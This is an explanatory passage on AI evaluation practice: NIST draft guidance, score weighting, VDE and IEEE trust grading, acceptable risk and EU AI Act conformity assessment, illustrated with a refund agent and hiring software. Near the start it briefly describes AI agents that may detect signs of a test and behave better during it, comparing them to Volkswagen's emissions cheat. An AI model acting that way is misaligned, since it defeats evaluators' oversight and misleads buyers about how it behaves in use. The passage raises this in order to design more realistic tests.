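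Results also go out of date. The retailer may start selling furniture, which customers return for different reasons than clothes, or the supplier may replace the language model inside the agent. The old results then describe an earlier version of the business or the product. Regular retesting can deal with this if the supplier announces its changes.

A harder problem is that a system may behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars polluted far more on the road. An AI agent could similarly change its behaviour in response to signs of a test, such as invented customer names or unusually tidy records, even if nobody had programmed it to. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly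 found AI evaluations easy to game.

More trials of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the system behaves in tests. The retailer could instead make its tests look like ordinary work by using real past requests with the personal details changed. It could then compare the test transcripts with a sample from actual use. A large difference would be a warning, though it might also come from a change in what customers ask.

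### Draft guidance on planning and reporting tests

NIST has been writing guidance on much of this, but most of it is still in draft. In January 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and no final version had appeared by early December.

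Rabanser and colleagues support the draft's advice to qualify claims about results and release transcripts, but they object that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent behaves consistently. Their case is strongest for agents that act without supervision. For a rough comparison of chatbots, an evaluator with a small budget may learn more by adding new questions than by repeating old ones.

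AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's guidance in July. The Network built the guidance on the draft of AI 800-2 and tells evaluators to choose tests that reflect how people will use a model. It leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so the retailer gets little help in deciding what a score means for its own customers.

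NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which it will give to standards bodies as a proposal. NIST's *Outline* (2025) treats evaluation as the general term and testing as one method of evaluation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. For example, a supplier can verify that the refund agent never pays more than $200 without approval. To validate the agent, someone has to know the retailer's business, including whether $200 is a sensible limit.

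According to the outline, many TEVV findings will be probabilities, results hold only for a limited time, and some objectives may be impossible to turn into testable criteria. An evaluator can also set the wrong boundary for a test. If an organisation tests the security of a model but not the infrastructure around it, the result does not show that the system is secure.

NIST does not plan to prescribe particular methods in its zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), because it thinks the field is changing too fast. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for this draft, while its zero draft on documentation had reached a full public draft. A finished TEVV draft would still have to go through the American committee INCITS/AI and then the international committee SC 42, where other members could change it.

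In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own assessments. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains that an organisation tests a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The draft works through an example assessment to illustrate the method. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which the retailer might apply to its refund agent as follows:

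1. **Articulate and organise:** The retailer decides that it wants faster refunds without paying the wrong people, and plans the assessment around that.
2. **Define and construct:** It chooses what to measure, such as wrong payments, inconsistent decisions and customers who give up, and designs a test for each.
3. **Apply and measure:** It runs past requests through the agent several times with different wording. For a month, the agent then drafts replies to real customers, and staff approve or correct them.
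4. **Synthesise and interrogate:** It compares the results, notes that it tested only messages in English, and decides whether the agent may pay small refunds by itself.

The month of supervised use would provide evidence that a benchmark can't, because the requests, customers and staff are real. But it would be too short to show that a mistake is very rare. At 200 requests a day, the retailer would receive about 6,000. If none of them led to a failure, that would be enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 2,000 requests.

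Marks, a consultant on technology risk, approves of the framework's lack of a standard list of tests because organisations can easily complete a checklist without assessing the right risk. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being useful when it becomes a target, and recommends combining several methods, including real-world tests.

Flexibility makes comparison harder, though. If two suppliers each design their own assessment, the retailer can't tell whether the better result comes from a better agent or an easier test. A shared programme such as AITE makes results comparable, but its tasks may have nothing to do with refunds. The retailer could get results that are both comparable and relevant by testing the two agents on the same sample of its own past requests, provided neither supplier has seen them.

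## How measurements are combined into scores and pass marks

After testing two refund agents on the same past requests, the retailer has several results for each and one contract to award. It still has to decide how much each quality should count and how well an agent must perform to be acceptable. The test results can help with these decisions but can't settle them.

Suppose the retailer has turned its results into scores out of 100. The fairness score reflects how evenly an agent treats customers who write fluent English and those who don't. System A scores 90 on robustness and 60 on fairness. System B scores 70 and 75.

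| Rule for choosing | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75 | 72.5 | A |
| Robustness 0.4, fairness 0.6 | 72 | 73 | B |
| At least 65 on each quality | Fails on fairness | Passes | B |

If $w$ is the weight on robustness and $1-w$ the weight on fairness, the totals are equal when

$$90w + 60(1-w) = 70w + 75(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

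A ranks above B only if robustness gets more than 43% of the weight. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, even if they look neutral. A buyer who sees only "75" and "72.5" can't tell that the order would reverse if fairness were given slightly more weight.

An average also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. That may be reasonable for speed and politeness, but an agent's ability to handle timeouts doesn't help a customer it wrongly refuses. A minimum prevents this, but it can be awkward, since a system with scores of 100 and 64 fails while one with 65 and 65 passes.

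### Scales and margins of error

The scores themselves depend on the formula used to convert a measurement to a scale. The retailer's hiring software lets through 50% of applicants under 30 and 80% of the others. If the fairness score is 100 minus the gap in percentage points, the software gets 70. If the score is the lower rate as a percentage of the higher one, it gets 62.5. With a pass mark of 65, the software passes under the first formula and fails under the second.

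Totals also have margins of error. Suppose each of the refund agents' four scores has a 95% margin of ±4 points. If all the errors are independent, each equally weighted total has a margin of about ±2.8 points, and the difference between the two totals has a margin of ±4, so System A's lead of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. If each system's robustness and fairness errors rise and fall together, perhaps because both scores come from the same unusual batch of customers, the margin on the difference grows to about ±5.7.

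*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) calculates margins of error for a composite score in two settings, credit scoring and an AI agent that makes a series of decisions. It finds that the results vary with the rule for combining the score's components, and recommends reporting the correlations between those components along with the score.

A buyer with forty bids to sort may still need a total score. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) accepts that the weights and the rules for combining measurements depend on the context and the designer, but asks designers to declare and justify them in a standard format so that regulators can compare providers and follow changes over time. For the refund agents, a declaration would at least show whether A's supplier had chosen equal weights because those weights ranked A first.

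### Separate grades in VDE SPEC 90012

VDE SPEC 90012, a specification from the German engineering association VDE, grades a product from A to G on each of five values, without combining the grades into a single total: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VDE based the grades on the energy label for household appliances (VDE, 2022). Buyers can see when one product is better on privacy and another on transparency.

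*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the VCIO method, which VDE developed with experts from several universities and from companies such as Siemens, SAP and BASF. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Fairness, for example, is a value, and one of its criteria is fairness during development. One indicator for this criterion is whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. The observables are the possible answers, each with a grade.

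To combine the grades, an assessor converts A to 0, B to 1 and so on down to 6 for G, takes the average and rounds it. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1 and gives a B. The assessor first combines indicator grades into a grade for each criterion, then combines criterion grades the same way into a grade for each value. Some indicators work like the retailer's minimum, in that a G on a "negative anchor" gives the criterion a G whatever the other answers are. An A on a "positive anchor" likewise gives the criterion an A.

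The last step has no anchors, and all criteria count equally. Fairness has three criteria, so working conditions in the supply chain (including those of people who label data) and ecological sustainability each count as much towards it as fairness during development.

| | Fairness during development | Working conditions | Ecology | Grade for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | G | A | A | C |
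| Product 2 | A | G | G | E |

Product 1 gets the better fairness grade even though its developer did nothing about fairness to users. Real products will rarely be this uneven, and a buyer who looked at the grades for each criterion would notice the problem. But giving five values separate grades does not remove the weights, because each grade is an average.

The comparison with energy labels is also limited because a refrigerator's grade depends on how much electricity it uses, while many VDE grades depend on what the developer did and documented. To get an A for fairness metrics, a developer must have several metrics that match its definition of fairness throughout the system's life, and must have developed them with affected groups and documented them publicly. The developer of the hiring software could meet all these conditions even if the software wrongly flagged dependable young applicants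 four times as often as older ones. One exception is the indicator for renewable energy in data centres, which has numerical cut-offs from 99% down to 20%.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) also grades how thoroughly a system has been assessed, using four levels for each of five dimensions. Level 2 requires basic steps to characterise the system, and level 4 requires a full analysis that also considers the people working with it. These grades can help a buyer judge how much evidence there is, but they don't replace the results of the assessment.

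Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grades, and the grades don't depend on how dangerous the product is. Companies, users and governments can set their own minimums, so a hospital might require at least a B for privacy. A later German scheme does take risk into account. VDE's *MISSION KI* (2025) announced a voluntary standard for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. The standard covers six qualities and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, also uses a VCIO catalogue. The assessor first examines what damage the system could do if it failed, and VDE says this analysis sets the priorities for the rest of the evaluation.

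### The draft IEEE standard

VDE's method is also one of the sources for a planned international standard. In November 2024, IEEE announced a joint specification with VDE and two French organisations, Positive AI and IRT SystemX (IEEE, 2024). It replaces pass or fail with grades for six principles and is meant to lead to an "AI Trust label". The partners gave the specification to an IEEE working group to turn into a standard, P8000.1.

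The working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026. IEEE's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* page lists P8000.1 as an active project authorised on 4 June 2026, so it is not yet a published standard.

IEEE describes a method that gives a system separate scores for seven principles: accountability, human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. The method is also meant to account for "interdependencies" between the principles. IEEE's summary gives no formula for this, but at least two kinds of dependence matter for the refund agent.

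One is overlap. A test might reword requests in the way that people do when English is their second language. An agent that fails it is less robust and also less fair, so a single fault lowers two scores, and a buyer could mistake it for two faults. The other is conflict. A supplier that deletes every record of customers' age and ethnicity protects their privacy, but then nobody can check whether the agent treats these groups equally. A method that ignored this would reward the supplier for privacy without showing what it cost. (Measures of fairness can also conflict with each other, as the hiring software showed.)

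IEEE wants assessors to choose criteria that fit regional norms, laws and cultural values. This makes sense for a worldwide standard, but the same score may mean different things in two countries. IEEE also intends P8000.1 to support rating services and certification. Seven scores can describe a system without a pass mark, but somebody must set one for certification, because a certifier has to refuse some systems.

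### What counts as an acceptable risk

The EU AI Act sets a kind of pass mark, though not a numerical one. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the residual risk (what remains after precautions) is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) notes that this applies both to each hazard and to the system as a whole, and that the Act doesn't fully determine how to judge what is acceptable. The whole system needs checking because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, the chance of at least one harm that year is about 18%.

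According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Act's risk categories don't define it that way either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as the result of an abstract assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. That assessment classes the hiring software as high-risk, but its supplier can't determine from the category whether wrongly flagging 20% of dependable young applicants is acceptable.

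Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to making acceptable risk the test at all. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, with a focus on AI in public institutions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The proposal aims at trustworthy AI and relies on conformity assessment before sale to ensure it.
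2. The assessment mainly establishes whether a system's risks are acceptable.
3. The proposal therefore treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
4. Calling a risk acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal leaves most such judgements to developers, who profit from selling the system.
5. Trustworthiness also depends on the institutions that use a system, and on controls, communication and accountability that continue for as long as they use it.
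6. A judgement of acceptable risk before sale therefore can't show that a system is trustworthy.

The two ideas certainly differ. An app that writes horoscopes poses very little risk, but nobody should rely on its predictions.

A defender of the Act can deny that it confuses them. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act as using risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness" within a larger system of governance. On this reading, the CE mark is a shortcut for people who can't inspect the software themselves, and public authorities oversee the process behind it. This is a fair answer to the third step, but it doesn't answer the fourth, because the quality of a proxy depends on the judgement behind it.

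On that step, a defender can say that developers know their systems best and that ordinary people may judge risks badly. Laux and colleagues themselves report a study of software that predicts reoffending, in which respondents were more troubled when it missed a future offender than when it wrongly labelled someone a future offender. Many criminal law systems have the opposite priority, so a threshold set by opinion poll could be unjust.

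But knowing about software does not qualify someone to decide what other people should have to put up with. Laux and colleagues also describe British research in which people judged government uses of data case by case, asking first whether the policy was worthwhile and whether data science would improve on older methods, and only then weighing the risks. A developer with a product to sell has little reason to ask whether the buyer needs it. The final Act does, however, require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the high-risk systems in Annex III.

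The fifth step is true but less damaging than it looks, because the Act, like the 2021 proposal, requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale. Laux and colleagues make a stronger point when they criticise the sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable. The CE mark has no grades, and products get it before anyone has seen them in ordinary use.

### Two limits for nuclear plants

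Some industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The limits are value judgements too, but anyone can read them and argue that they are too high.

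Nobody can run a plant for a million years to check. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a fatal accident requires two safety pumps to fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001$$

That is 1 in a million, but only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood that stops both, the chance of losing both pumps is about 1 in 10,000. The plant would go from the lower limit to the upper one even though the quality of each pump stayed the same.

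AI developers would struggle to make this calculation. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and a second model that checks the first may make the same mistakes, particularly if both learned from similar data. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million by testing alone, developers would need about three million trials without a failure. Unfairness and loss of privacy are also harder to count than deaths.

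*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of ability, such as being able to seriously help someone make a weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, but the threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain after safeguards are added.

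Many of these developers also assess marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and a baseline. The result depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model only with the one before it, a 10% increase in risk may look small each time, but five such increases raise the risk by 61%.

### Thresholds for each sector

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that a general AI standard can't contain meaningful numerical limits, because the same error rate may be tolerable in content moderation and unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that set out the process, the families of test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector profiles that set operating conditions and thresholds. A medical profile and a railway profile could use the same basic robustness tests with different pass marks.

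For medical software that helps decide which patients to treat first, the profile might set a minimum sensitivity (the share of real cases that the software finds) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears). Bisconti and Galisai would tie both to stated ranges of prevalence. A pass mark that suits an emergency department could be useless for routine screening, where the condition is rarer. If a stroke detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of the scans show a stroke, about half of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of the scans show a stroke, about one alarm in eleven is correct, and doctors may start to ignore them.

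A threshold also needs a measurement that different laboratories can reproduce, but many AI systems give different outputs on identical inputs. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, instead of requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software version and the random settings to get a baseline. It would then vary the conditions as they would in use and report how much the result changed. If one laboratory measured the stroke detector's sensitivity at 95% and another at 93%, the result would count as reproduced under a standard that allowed three percentage points of variation.

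This definition is practical, but it requires someone to choose another number. Stability must also be kept separate from the pass mark, because a detector that missed half of all strokes in every laboratory would still count as stable. If the minimum sensitivity is 94%, the detector passes in one laboratory and fails in the other, so the profile must state whether the average or the worst result counts.

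Bisconti and Galisai's paper makes a proposal and does not report a trial of it. The proposal is easiest to apply in sectors such as medicine and rail, which already have safety rules and regulators to build on. Two layers can leave gaps if the sector's authority and the AI authority each assume that the other is checking something. The proposal leaves open who should write a profile for hiring, where a pass mark would set how much unfairness applicants have to accept. Whether a standards committee has the legitimacy to make that choice is a separate dispute.

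Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring, when nobody knows the right threshold. The retailer could let its agent pay refunds of up to $20 to one customer in fifty, and raise both limits if the trial went well. The retailer would still have to decide in advance how many wrong payments would make it stop.

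## How conformity assessment works under the EU AI Act

The supplier of the hiring software has to make similar decisions before it can sell to retailers in the EU. Under the EU AI Act it is a provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. For hiring software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Nobody outside the company has to test the software or read its documentation before it goes on sale.

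The procedure isn't compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for hiring software and the other high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Parliament and the Council adopted the change on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. They said this was mainly because the supporting standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

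### Is the software high-risk?

The provider starts by classifying its own product, which it must do before the sale. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, according to a Mondaq article on the Commission's draft guidelines. A product can count as high-risk even if nobody has used it yet.

This gives suppliers some control over whether their systems count as high-risk. A tool for summarising documents isn't high-risk if its maker never offers it for assessing job applicants. If a retailer uses the tool to rank applicants anyway, the retailer has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original maker must then normally hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access. But if the maker clearly specified that its tool must not be turned into a high-risk system, it owes none of this, and the retailer could be legally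 responsible for software it can't examine.

The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as a program that only sorts applications by date. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, such as a product that predicts which applicants will soon leave.

### The requirements

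Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. For the hiring software, they raise questions like these:

| Article | Subject | What the supplier has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Which risks to applicants remain, and are they acceptable? |
| 10 | Data | Do the past applications resemble the people who will apply? |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Could an authority check the software from the file? |
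| 12 | Record-keeping | Do the logs help someone trace a faulty prediction? |
| 13 | Transparency | Can the retailer understand the output and its limits? |
| 14 | Human oversight | Can a recruiter notice a bad prediction and overrule it? |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Is 86% accuracy enough, and can a hidden instruction in a CV fool the software? |

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the software. None of these articles gives a number the supplier could compare with its 86%.

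### Presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees can still act, but it has to show what is wrong.

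Following a standard is voluntary. The supplier could devise its own way of testing for bias, but it would have to persuade the authorities that its method satisfies the law, without knowing in advance whether they would agree. In its request for standards, the European Commission specifies that the presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard, or the cited part of it, covers. A standard for logging would therefore give no presumption about accuracy.

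The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, and the rest were still in development. iTeh Standards, a standards retailer, lists drafts from July 2026 on logging (*prEN 18229-1*) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*).

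By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points their makers to a code of practice instead, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 covers

The only finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first building blocks and names Article 17 as the part of the Act it mainly supports.

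The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has chapters on management's responsibilities, staff competence, data management, verification and validation, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. This is an unusual definition, since a buyer would probably expect "quality" to include how well the software works.

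EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so following it gives no presumption that the training data are suitable under Article 10 or that the software is accurate enough under Article 15. (The draft also matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, but certification to that standard brings no presumption under the Act.)

### The technical file

The supplier has to write a technical file whichever standards it uses. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises what Annex IV requires in this file. The file must describe the system's purpose, parts and development, explain the choice of performance metrics, and cover risk management, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It must also list any harmonised standards the supplier applied.

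Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups as well as overall. In the retailer's trial, the software was correct for 80% of applicants under 30 and 92% of the others, so the file would have to show a gap that isn't visible in the overall figure of 86%. A reader would also need the false-positive rates to know who is harmed by the mistakes.

Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form for the file. The European Union also extended a simpler version of the quality management system from the smallest companies to most small and medium-sized ones.

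Neither the public nor the retailer can see the technical file, but the retailer receives the instructions for use, which must state the software's accuracy and known limitations. These instructions will probably be more useful than the CE mark for choosing between two products, since every lawful product carries the mark.

### Internal control or a notified body

Once the technical file is complete, the supplier of the hiring software assesses itself through a procedure called internal control. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the supplier verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical file to see whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file. In the terms used for the coffee pot, this is a first-party assessment.

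The alternative is a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended law, divides the systems as follows.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition (point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
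| The same biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, except that a public authority acts as the notified body |
| High-risk AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

The stroke detector belongs in the last row. If medical device law already requires a notified body to assess it, that body will check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The body can examine the training data, ask for more tests and run its own if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. The stroke detector therefore gets an independent check that a system used on job applicants doesn't.

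Recital 125 of the Act explains why most Annex III systems don't need an outside assessor. Professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but these systems pose different kinds of risk, so the legislature limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". The concern is reasonable, because an inspector who knows how lifts fail may not know how to check a hiring model for age discrimination. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law.

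The lack of harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 affects the two groups of Annex III systems differently. If the rules applied today, the provider of an emotion recognition system would therefore have to go to a notified body. The provider of the hiring software would still assess its own system, with no standard for accuracy or data to follow and no outsider to check its judgement.

### Declaration, CE mark and monitoring

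If the supplier concludes that its software complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for that compliance. It adds the CE mark, registers the software in the EU database and keeps the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. An authority that finds a breach can order corrections or take the software off the market. Fines for most breaches of the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

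The supplier then has to monitor how the software performs in use and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply.

Monitoring this product will be especially hard because the retailer never learns whether the people it rejected would have stayed. The supplier could occasionally repeat the original trial with a small random sample of flagged applicants, but it would need a retailer willing to hire them.

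### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out one way a provider might assess its own system, using the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor estimates how much is at stake in each area, answers the questions with evidence, and uses it to argue that the system is good enough.

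Their system came from an art installation in which a webcam captures the viewer's face and a film changes with their emotions. The original software was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it and assessed the copy. The copy classified emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and was right 54% of the time.

Its documentation didn't show how unsure the model was. On average it gave its chosen emotion a probability of about 27%, when an even split between four emotions would be 25%. Autischer and colleagues also calculated the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

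$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i \qquad H_{\max} = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$$

The model's entropy was 1.38, almost the maximum. The training images also came without any record of age, sex or race, so nobody could check the model for fairness.

They then built a larger model, added another set of images and labelled all the faces by group.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
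| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by group | Not tested | 70% for women, 66% for men; about 70% for white, 67% for Asian and 62% for Black people |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not tested | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They found the catalogue most valuable as a guide during development, because its questions had led them to look for these problems. This is some evidence that structured self-assessment can improve a system. However, the new model also had over 300,000 adjustable parameters, up from about 1,700, and a developer might have tried a larger model without a questionnaire.

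The rise in confidence is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a developer can make a model more confident by rescaling its outputs without changing any answers. If 79% is the improved model's average confidence over all its predictions, the model is also overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time.

The result for older people is more worrying. The model passed the 60% accuracy minimum with 68% overall, even though it got most faces of people over 70 wrong. Autischer and colleagues report this openly. They couldn't find more images of older people, didn't consider them the installation's main audience, and wrote that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. That may be acceptable for an art installation. But they also describe the gaps between groups as within acceptable bounds, and someone who read only the conclusion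 would not learn about the exception.

Their assessment covered two of the six areas. They ran out of time to assess others that also carried medium risk. The group labels came from another program that guesses age, sex and race from faces, so errors in the labels could distort the comparison.

None of this would have satisfied the Act, because the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and completing it isn't one of the Act's procedures. A provider would still need a quality management system, a full technical file and a monitoring plan. Emotion recognition is also one of the few uses for which providers can't self-certify without harmonised standards.

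### Systems that change after assessment

A conformity assessment covers the software as it was when assessed, but suppliers often change their software. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose the supplier wrote in its technical file that it would retrain the hiring software every month and keep its accuracy between 84% and 88%. Retraining within those limits is a planned change and needs no new assessment. Replacing the language model inside the software probably does need one, if the supplier didn't describe the change in the file and the new model could behave differently. The supplier itself decides whether a new assessment is needed and carries it out.

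Ferrario describes a harder case, a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month. The provider also adds rules to reduce unfairness by age and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system. Many doctors disagree and want a new assessment. Twelve institutions have bought licences, so whether the system counts as the same one affects more than one hospital.

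To settle such disputes, Ferrario proposes a test with three parts. The function $F$ is what the system is for. The trustworthiness profile $P$ is the list of requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The trustworthiness level $L$ combines how well it meets them into one figure that can change over time. A system at time $t_2$ is the same one as at $t_1$ only if all three match:

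$$F(t_1) = F(t_2) \qquad P(t_1) = P(t_2) \qquad L(t_1) = L(t_2)$$

In the hospital, the new fairness rules and explanations change the system's profile. Unless the provider had planned for them, the system therefore counts as a new one, even though its accuracy is stable. This result is useful because the provider was relying on accuracy alone, which would not have shown the change.

The third condition creates a problem. Suppose the hiring software's level is the average of its accuracy score of 86 and its fairness score of 70.

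| | Accuracy | Fairness | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the assessment | 86 | 70 | 78 |
| After update 1 | 90 | 66 | 78 |
| After update 2 | 88 | 74 | 81 |

Under a strict reading of the test, the software is unchanged after update 1, which made it less fair, and a new system after update 2, which improved it in both respects. A regulator would presumably want nearly the opposite. The regulator could allow small changes in the level and set a minimum for each quality, but somebody would have to choose those numbers too. Ferrario offers the framework as a way of thinking about audits, not as a tested procedure.

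Ferrario's advice to state the intended purpose precisely is easier to follow. "Support for recruitment" is so broad that almost no change to the system would alter that purpose. If the file instead says that the software predicts which applicants for warehouse jobs will leave within six months, an authority can see at once that using it to choose managers is a new purpose.

Providers also sell several versions of a system at the same time. In another of Ferrario's examples, a company offers face recognition systems to two airports. The systems are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The buyers consider them the same product, but the seller considers them different. Under Ferrario's test, whether they are the same system depends on whether speed belongs in the profile. The Act has no test of its own for deciding whether separate Annex III systems are the same. The question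 matters most when something goes wrong. If one retailer's copy of the hiring software turns out to discriminate, an authority has to decide whether the finding also applies to another retailer's slightly different copy.

The 2026 amendment has made this question more pressing. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can go on selling the same "type and model" without assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that adapts its software for each customer will want to argue that all the copies are the same model. It may also hesitate to fix a serious bias, because a significant redesign would bring the system under the full rules.

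### Too much or too little?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the requirements instead of reducing them. The European Union concedes that the burden has been heavier than expected, and blames missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

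Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, on top of what the company would spend anyway. Most of this cost is probably fixed, so it is a greater burden for small suppliers. Spread over 1,000 customers, it comes to about €24 to €40 each, but a new company with ten customers would have to recover at least €2,385 from each. The estimate may be too low while standards are missing, since a supplier has to pay someone to work out what the law requires and may still get it wrong.

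The assessment could be worth its cost if it improves the software, but applicants would gain nothing if the supplier only wrote more documentation. In the retailer's trial, the hiring software wrongly flagged 140 dependable people out of 2,000 applicants. If an assessment costing €40,400 led the supplier to prevent a quarter of those mistakes, it would cost about €1,150 per mistake prevented in one round of hiring at one retailer. That figure would be much lower once other retailers used the improved version.

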